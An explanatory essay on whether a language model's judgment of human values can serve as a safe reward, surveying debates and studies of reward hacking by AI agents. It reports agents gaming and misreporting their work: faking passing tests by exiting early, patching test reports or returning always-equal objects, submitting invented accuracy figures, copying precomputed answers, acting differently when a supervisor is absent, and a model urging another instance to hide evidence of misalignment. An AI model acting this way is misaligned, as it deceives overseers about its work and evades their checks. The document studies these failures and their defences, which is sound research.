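A function could represent human values accurately in ordinary cases and still fail when an agent tries to maximise it. This objection would apply even if designers could make an AI pursue any function they liked.

Soares gives the example of a woman in labour whose driver has a flat tyre. GPT-4 correctly answers that the driver should call for help, but Soares thinks the hard part was always finding something that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it. He recalls Yudkowsky suggesting that an AI could test whether it was being trained on people's values or on their approval by constructing an outcome that looks good to them but isn't. If people rate that outcome highly, their approval doesn't match their values.

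Soares argues that human answers to ethical questions, even good ones, don't contain enough information to determine what a powerful optimiser should do. He isn't asking for an AI with better morals than people have.

Suppose the narrator of the Outcome Pump story could replace distance with a current model's judgment of the outcome. The model would give the explosion and the broken neck very low scores, and this would fix every failure in the story. But the pump would then select whatever outcome the model scored highest, which might involve a corrupted sensor or a faked phone call from the mother.

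If the model scored the fake no higher than a real rescue, the pump would still almost always produce the real rescue, because it was much more likely to begin with. The fake would win only if the model scored it higher and the pump favored high scores strongly enough to outweigh the difference in likelihood. The problem is often worse for an agent in training, because the false success is easier to reach than the real one, just as turning over a Lego block is easier than stacking it.

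Yudkowsky adds that any function has to exist in the physical world. If a person supplies the reward by pressing a button, a capable AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. A language model runs on a computer, so it would presumably be open to similar interference, however good its judgment was.

#### How Barnett answers

Barnett answers in part that critics have raised the standard. He reads Yudkowsky's essay as describing the judgments a person would actually make, which are complicated but finite. Yudkowsky has also said he would prefer enhancing human intelligence to building a new AI from scratch, and Barnett points out that enhanced people wouldn't have superhuman moral judgment. Barnett asks whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would really destroy the world.

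One participant, who thought human-level moral judgment wasn't enough, answered "probably yes". Bensinger disagreed, saying the difficulty didn't depend on solving new problems in moral philosophy. He would be satisfied with an AI that safely built one useful technology and then shut itself down.

Barnett also expects that people can keep supervising AIs accurately, because checking work is usually easier than producing it and because supervisors can use tools with no goals of their own to evaluate and monitor an AI. Supervisors could then stay in control and keep giving accurate rewards, leaving the AI little chance to exploit them.

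This answer is better than the appeal to consistency, since a standard can be inconsistent with an old essay and still be right. But it makes safety depend partly on continued checking, not only on a model that knows what people value. Barnett accepts that a human-level statement of values might produce strange errors when a system optimises it to the extreme. He thinks large numbers of human-level AIs with good values could help people deal with those errors.

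The disagreement between Barnett and Soares is narrower than the argument over old essays suggests. Both expect human-level judgment to run into trouble under extreme optimisation, but they disagree about how serious the trouble will be and whether better supervision can be available in time.

#### Whether people could do the same job

Bensinger also asked what a human-level judge adds, since people already have human-level judgment. A program could dial a random phone number and ask a stranger what is good, and it would be just as short as one that calls GPT.

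Defenders of Barnett's argument replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model can read the whole situation and answer far more often. This is an advantage in reinforcement learning, since few people would have had the patience to compare all of Motif's NetHack messages. But even a language model was too slow to label most of what ONI's agents saw, and speed doesn't help when an outcome would fool both the model and the stranger.

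### Language-model rewards as a small test

Another participant asked Barnett if he was proposing to have a future model judge whether outcomes are good and then train an agent on its judgments. He said this was basically right, although a real system would need much more engineering. He put the chance of the plan working to his satisfaction above 50%, assuming developers could also get the agent to pursue the objective.

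Baumli and colleagues had already built a very small version, in which agents trained only on a vision-language model's judgment. It mostly worked, but the robot in the 2026 nut-assembly experiment learned to collect false positives. Experiments like these train an agent on a model's judgment, so they can test whether a model that is accurate in ordinary cases stays accurate when the agent chooses the cases. It did not in Crafter, where a model that was accurate on test examples still worked poorly as a reward.

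This counts against inferring a safe reward directly from a model's good answers. It is weaker evidence for Soares's claim about human values, because most of the errors were failures to see what had happened. A person watching the robot would have noticed that the nut wasn't in place. The judge fell short of the human standard Barnett requires, so the experiment can't show that this standard is too low.

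Wang's gridworld is a better example, although it is tiny. Many people would rate killing a person and breaking a vase much as GPT-3.5 did, if asked about one event at a time. The ratings became a terrible objective only when the system added them up and ten vases outweighed a life, which is close to what Soares describes. Asking the model to compare whole paths fixed the problem, as Barnett might have expected, so it did have the relevant knowledge.

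To test whether human-level judgment is enough, researchers would have to train agents for a long time on careful human judgments and look for outcomes that people first approve but reject after investigation. Lee and colleagues used a person as one source of reward for their robot arm, but the training was too short and the tasks too simple to show where the person's judgment would have failed.

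Opening a drawer also involves almost none of the conflicts between values that make the burning building case difficult. These experiments reveal little about whether an AI would pursue human values. The agents began with no goals that could compete with the reward, and the researchers mostly measured behaviour in settings like those used in training. An agent that had learned a slightly different goal could have behaved the same way.

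In most of the experiments, the agent could not interfere with the judge. The system that overwrote its judge's rubric in Wahi's tests is a partial exception, but it was allowed to rewrite the rubric, so its behavior was very different from an AI seizing the button that controls its reward.

### What would change each side's mind

Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people. He also asked Soares to name a judgment that people can make but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. A clear failure of this kind would count against Barnett's view. GPT-5's large errors in scoring robot videos come close to such a failure, but they are weak evidence about moral judgment.

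Some participants doubted the prediction itself. One drew a comparison with self-driving cars, where engineers found it far easier to build a system that is usually right than one that reliably avoids mistakes. This difference matters more with an optimiser, because it can keep searching until it finds the cases where the system is wrong.

Soares proposed a test in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, or remove all later writing by his own intellectual community, and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to suggest, without help, that the machines should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If one did, he would take it as some evidence of deep and original thinking about the problem.

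He called this only loosely related to the ability in question, and it wouldn't settle the matter for him. He thinks this indirect approach is probably the right answer to the difficulty of describing human values, which puts him closer to Barnett on this point than the argument suggests. But he would want the machine to defer to careful people. If it deferred to a language model's representation of those people, small errors in representing human reflection could grow into large differences in the outcome.

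A participant who shared much of MIRI's view said he would revise his view if developers could make language models that nobody can jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules), without extra input or output filters. This test is more practical than Soares's because it checks whether a model still behaves well when people search hard for exceptions.

Bensinger wanted a concrete account of how good language understanding would help people control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's position is harder to test with current models because he considers accurate predictions of human judgment the wrong kind of evidence. Even a perfect score on Barnett's test would presumably not change his mind.

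## Agents that understand the task and game it, and how to set their objectives

In most of the experiments so far, the agent began with no knowledge of the world, and a language model's prior reached it only through the reward. Many agents are now language models themselves, which puts the prior in the policy too. Such an agent can often tell what the user wants, so ignorance of the goal no longer explains why it games a task. It may also know the loopholes from the start. The NetHack agent had to find a hallucinated oracle by chance before it could learn to look for one, but a model that has read about software testing may already know how to fake a passing test.

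In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models extra training on about 47,000 synthetic documents describing three tricks that make failing code pass its tests. One trick ends the test program early with a success signal, another returns an object that compares as equal to any answer, and the third adds a file that changes failures to passes in the test report. The documents also described these tricks as misaligned behaviour. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on programming problems, using an evaluator that the tricks could fool and a prompt that didn't mention the tricks. All four models learned to use them, although one learned later and used them less often.

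The models had learned about the loopholes and the disapproval from the same documents, and the reward favoured using the loopholes. The documents focused on these tricks far more than ordinary text does, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Safety gridworlds in text

AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of nine small environments from 2017. In five of them, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the set into text. At each step, the model received a grid of symbols, its last few moves and four possible moves. The prompt didn't mention the goal, the reward or any safety rule.

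The two most relevant environments are Absent Supervisor and Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a short path through a square where it loses points only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden score includes the penalty either way. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow squares in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

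| Model | Absent Supervisor, reward | Absent Supervisor, hidden score | Boat Race, reward | Boat Race, hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears without any training, which seems too strong. The models never saw the reward, so they couldn't have been aiming for it. In Absent Supervisor, they took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like missing the rule than exploiting the supervisor's absence. GPT-5-mini did step back and forth in Boat Race, but it earned less reward than the model that completed laps.

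Some of the results support the view that language-model priors reduce gaming. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from the grid that it should complete laps, although it hadn't been told to. All four models scored close to the maximum on Island Navigation without a hint about water, whereas the earlier GPT-3 experiment had relied on one. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9.1 to 22.0, though it still scored much lower than the Thinking version had without being told.

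An agent can also score well by accident. In an environment that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it misidentified the square that interrupts it as an item to collect and moved onto it.

#### What reinforcement learning changed

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. The algorithm samples four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both measures, with no comparable gap between them.

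Training raised the reward and opened a gap between it and the hidden score. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over one arrow, which earned a reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters ended with a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion, the reward was about 40 and the hidden score about 25.

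The larger model's result may be more worrying. An agent that always took the short path would lose points whenever the supervisor was present, so a score near the maximum of roughly 40 suggests that the model took that path mainly when the supervisor was absent. This is an inference from averages, and the researchers had to stop the largest runs before they fully converged.

The researchers attribute the gaming to poor exploration. On their account, a language model is competent enough to find a nearby reward at once, so it never tries the safer alternative. They tried several remedies:

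- giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes
- prompting the model to explore, which only delayed the gaming
- showing it 10 past steps instead of 2
- rewarding it for varied outputs, which had no effect at a low setting and produced incoherent text at a high one.

None of these removed the problem, but the design of the rewards is a simpler explanation that fits at least as well. In Boat Race, completing laps earned Qwen3-235B-Thinking a reward of 24.1, barely more than the 22 from going back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the short path earns a higher reward when the supervisor is away. Better exploration can't fix a reward that hardly favours the intended behaviour, or favours something else.

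Only the model's own understanding could have pushed it towards laps, and these small models had shown little understanding of the task before training. The researchers didn't train Qwen3-235B-Thinking the same way. Doing so would have better tested whether a model keeps pursuing an intention it has already worked out.

### A benchmark with the shortcuts left in

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested larger models on more realistic work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. A grader outside the agents' reach recomputed the answers, and automatic rules searched each run's logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 of the flagged runs and disagreed with the rules on three.

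Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, with more data, decoys and tighter limits but the same available shortcuts. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
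| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Rates rose for all 13 models on the harder versions. The rise for either Claude 4.5 model could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be. Successful honest runs used a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Thaman's explanation is that agents turn to exploits when honest work becomes complicated relative to cheating.

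Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale. Most of these rationales read like ordinary remarks about saving time. In one case, o3 had to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them in two tool calls instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a small model. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

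The second case is clearly gaming, but the first is more debatable, since the instructions didn't forbid reading that folder and a careful employee might have used the file too. Exploits like the first made up 24% of the total, so the rates depend partly on what Thaman counted as an exploit. The most common kind, at 31%, was skipping or faking required steps, which is harder to excuse.

#### Training can push either way

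The near-zero rates are good evidence that training can suppress gaming. The two Claude 4.5 models completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, about as many as o3 at 87.9%, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain their low exploit rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company, had an exploit rate of 3.9%.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have the opposite effect. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training, but their later training differed, and R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after such training. In every pair, the later model gamed 32% to 170% more often. Averaged over the models, the rate rose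 by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others. Some of the increase reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't do enough of a task to game it.

The Claude models also went through reinforcement learning, as part of a broader process meant to make them safe and helpful. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to produce gaming. The behavior it rewards and the other training that accompanies it probably matter more than the method itself.

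A low rate of gaming in one setting may not carry over to another. Hu and colleagues showed agents ten solutions to other problems, written by a model that had learned to game its tests, and said that the solutions had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 then gamed the tests in 84.9% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The example solutions used a file that alters the test report. This file resembles ordinary testing software, so some agents may have copied it without recognising that it was a way to game the tests.

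### Recognising gaming and excusing it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models, mainly OpenAI's o3, gamed software tasks even though they could say that this was unwanted. So asking a model whether it approves of gaming is a poor way to predict whether it will game a task.

Hu and colleagues studied this more closely in one 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on programming problems with a prompt that described the three tricks and said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The model learned to use them anyway, and when later asked multiple-choice questions about them, it still correctly identified them as reward hacks.

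The model usually judged correctly whether somebody else's code was a hack, but when the researchers asked about code it was considering writing itself, it often claimed that the trick *prevented* reward hacking. In its reasoning during the programming tasks, it acknowledged only 1.7% of its hacks, did not mention 37.1%, and presented 61.2% as legitimate.

This result is narrow evidence because it comes from one small model, whose explanations may be phrases that training happened to reinforce. Gemma-3-12B openly acknowledged about 90% of its hacks under the same prompt. The result still counts against the simple hope that a model will apply the rules it learned in pretraining to its own behavior, because the small model kept its knowledge of the rule but failed to apply it to itself.

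#### How to score a model that cheats

Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

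| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would get the last one, which is at least 24 times the first. (OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

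OpenAI also told METR about incidents it had found itself, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR still found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably catch more serious problems too. But METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection, which complicates the case for suppression. The near-zero rates in Thaman's benchmark came from logs of what the agents did, so they don't depend on the agents' honesty, but any exploit the rules didn't cover would not have been counted.

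### Ways to set the objective

An agent can know what people value and still act against it, even if Barnett is right that a model's answers could adequately state those values. A designer therefore has to consider what each way of setting an objective requires of the prior. Potential-based shaping doesn't help the designer choose among them, because the task reward still defines success.

| Method | What the prior has to get right |
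|---|---|
| Language-model scores with independent checks | Whatever the checks don't cover |
| The stated reward as evidence | Which objectives the designer might have had in mind |
| Asking the user | When the intention is unclear |
| Limits on optimisation | How the agent behaves before training |

#### Scores with an independent check

A language model can score the parts of a task that no program can measure, while a separate check confirms the outcome. The agent is rewarded only if it passes both. In the earlier example of a new agent that succeeds once in a thousand episodes, the judge gave 95 deserved rewards and 999 undeserved ones. If a second check accepted every real success and wrongly passed 5% of failures, independently of the judge, about 50 undeserved rewards would remain. The deserved share would rise from 9% to 66%.

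The best evidence comes from Thaman, who reran the benchmark with better defences. These included protecting the files used for scoring, verifying each step and limiting what the agents could read. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Many exploits evidently depended on easy opportunities that a designer can remove.

However, nobody trained the agents against the new defences, so the result doesn't show how well the defences would withstand optimisation. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. The tasks also had answers that a program could recompute, and the method, like repairing a reward, is weakest where no such program exists.

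A second language model can replace the program, but two similar models may share the same blind spots, and then the errors in the example above would no longer be independent. Hu and colleagues found that having another agent review the code reduced the number of hacks in the final submissions, but the reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out a different weakness in programs, which is that a check on the final answer rewards a lucky guess with an invented explanation as much as sound reasoning.

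#### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat its reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. The agent considers many possible true objectives and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(true objective | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true objective) × P(true objective)

*Inverse Reward Design* assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment. The first factor on the right is therefore high when the stated reward leads to behaviour in that environment that scores well under the true objective.

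Suppose a designer's reward doesn't mention water. If the training environment was dry, the omission reveals nothing about whether water is harmful. If it had puddles, the omission suggests that water is safe, because a designer who minded would probably have noticed the robot driving through them. Take the earlier robot, whose wet route is worth 0.91 and whose dry route is worth 0.88, and suppose that water damage would cost it 0.2:

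- After training in a dry world, the robot still thinks there is a 50% chance that water is harmful. It expects 0.81 from the wet route, so it stays dry.
- After training among puddles, it considers how likely the omission was. If a designer who minded would be nine times less likely to leave out a penalty, the 50% falls to 10%. The wet route is then worth 0.89, and the robot takes it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximate versions of this calculation to plan cautiously in new environments. They report that this helped reduce side effects and reward hacking. Their work predates language-model agents, so it provides little evidence about how well the method would work with them.

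The last factor in the formula is a prior over objectives, and a language model is an obvious candidate to supply it. *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)* makes few assumptions about the possible objectives, but requires a prior and a practical way to update it. A language model could give some probability to objectives that penalize water damage before anyone mentioned water. But if it gave the true objective zero probability, no amount of evidence could raise that probability.

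The method's main weakness is its assumption that the reward works as intended in the training environment. In the Lego task, the reward was already flawed during training, and turning the block over was the easy way to score. An agent that assumed the designer had chosen the reward sensibly could conclude that people wanted the block upside down. A strong enough prior in favour of stacking might prevent this, but the method would then rely mostly on the language model.

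#### Asking when the intention is unclear

An agent that is uncertain about its objective can ask the user. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning (2021)* describes a version of inverse reward design that does this in situations where its uncertainty is high. In the example with a 50% chance of damage, the robot could ask whether the wet route was safe and take it whenever it was. This would raise its average return from 0.88 to about 0.90, so asking is worthwhile only if it reduces the return by less than about 0.02. By the same calculation, asking would be worthwhile much more often when the stakes are larger.

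The closest evidence from language-model agents comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who gave models an acceptable alternative to gaming impossible tasks. In one task, a model had to complete several data-entry jobs, but the file describing one of them was empty. Some models invented an answer in the right format. When the prompt included an instruction to skip anything they couldn't do, the rate of gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%.

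The same approach worked less well on programming problems with an incorrect test. The models could stop without submitting anything, but many still wrote code that passed the incorrect test. Stopping is also easier than asking a question, because the agent doesn't have to decide what to ask or wait for a reply.

Asking the user for clarification helps when an agent recognises that it doesn't know what the user wants. It does little when the agent knows the intention and games the task anyway, or when it regards its shortcut as ordinary good sense and so has no reason to ask. In many of the rationales in Thaman's benchmark, the agent regards its shortcut as good sense.

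#### Limits on optimisation

A designer can also accept that the reward is flawed and limit how far training pursues it. Wang, Tian and colleagues give the usual form, in which training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The constant β sets how strongly training penalises change. The best policy under this formula multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose gaming earns 1 more than honest work. The table shows how often the trained model would game a task:

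| Gaming before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 13.9% | 54% | Over 99.9% |

The method therefore relies on the agent's habits before training. A fairly strong limit curbs the use of a loophole that the starting model almost never exploits. It does much less for a model that already games as often as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in Thaman's benchmark, and a weak limit fails in both cases.

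The best evidence for such limits comes from experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a well-chosen limit made flawed proxies useful in all five environments. Çağatan and Zhao trained their models with a small penalty of this kind, and the models still learned to game the task, but they didn't test a larger penalty. The right limit is hard to choose without a measure of true success, and a limit that is too strict prevents the agent from learning better ways to do the task.
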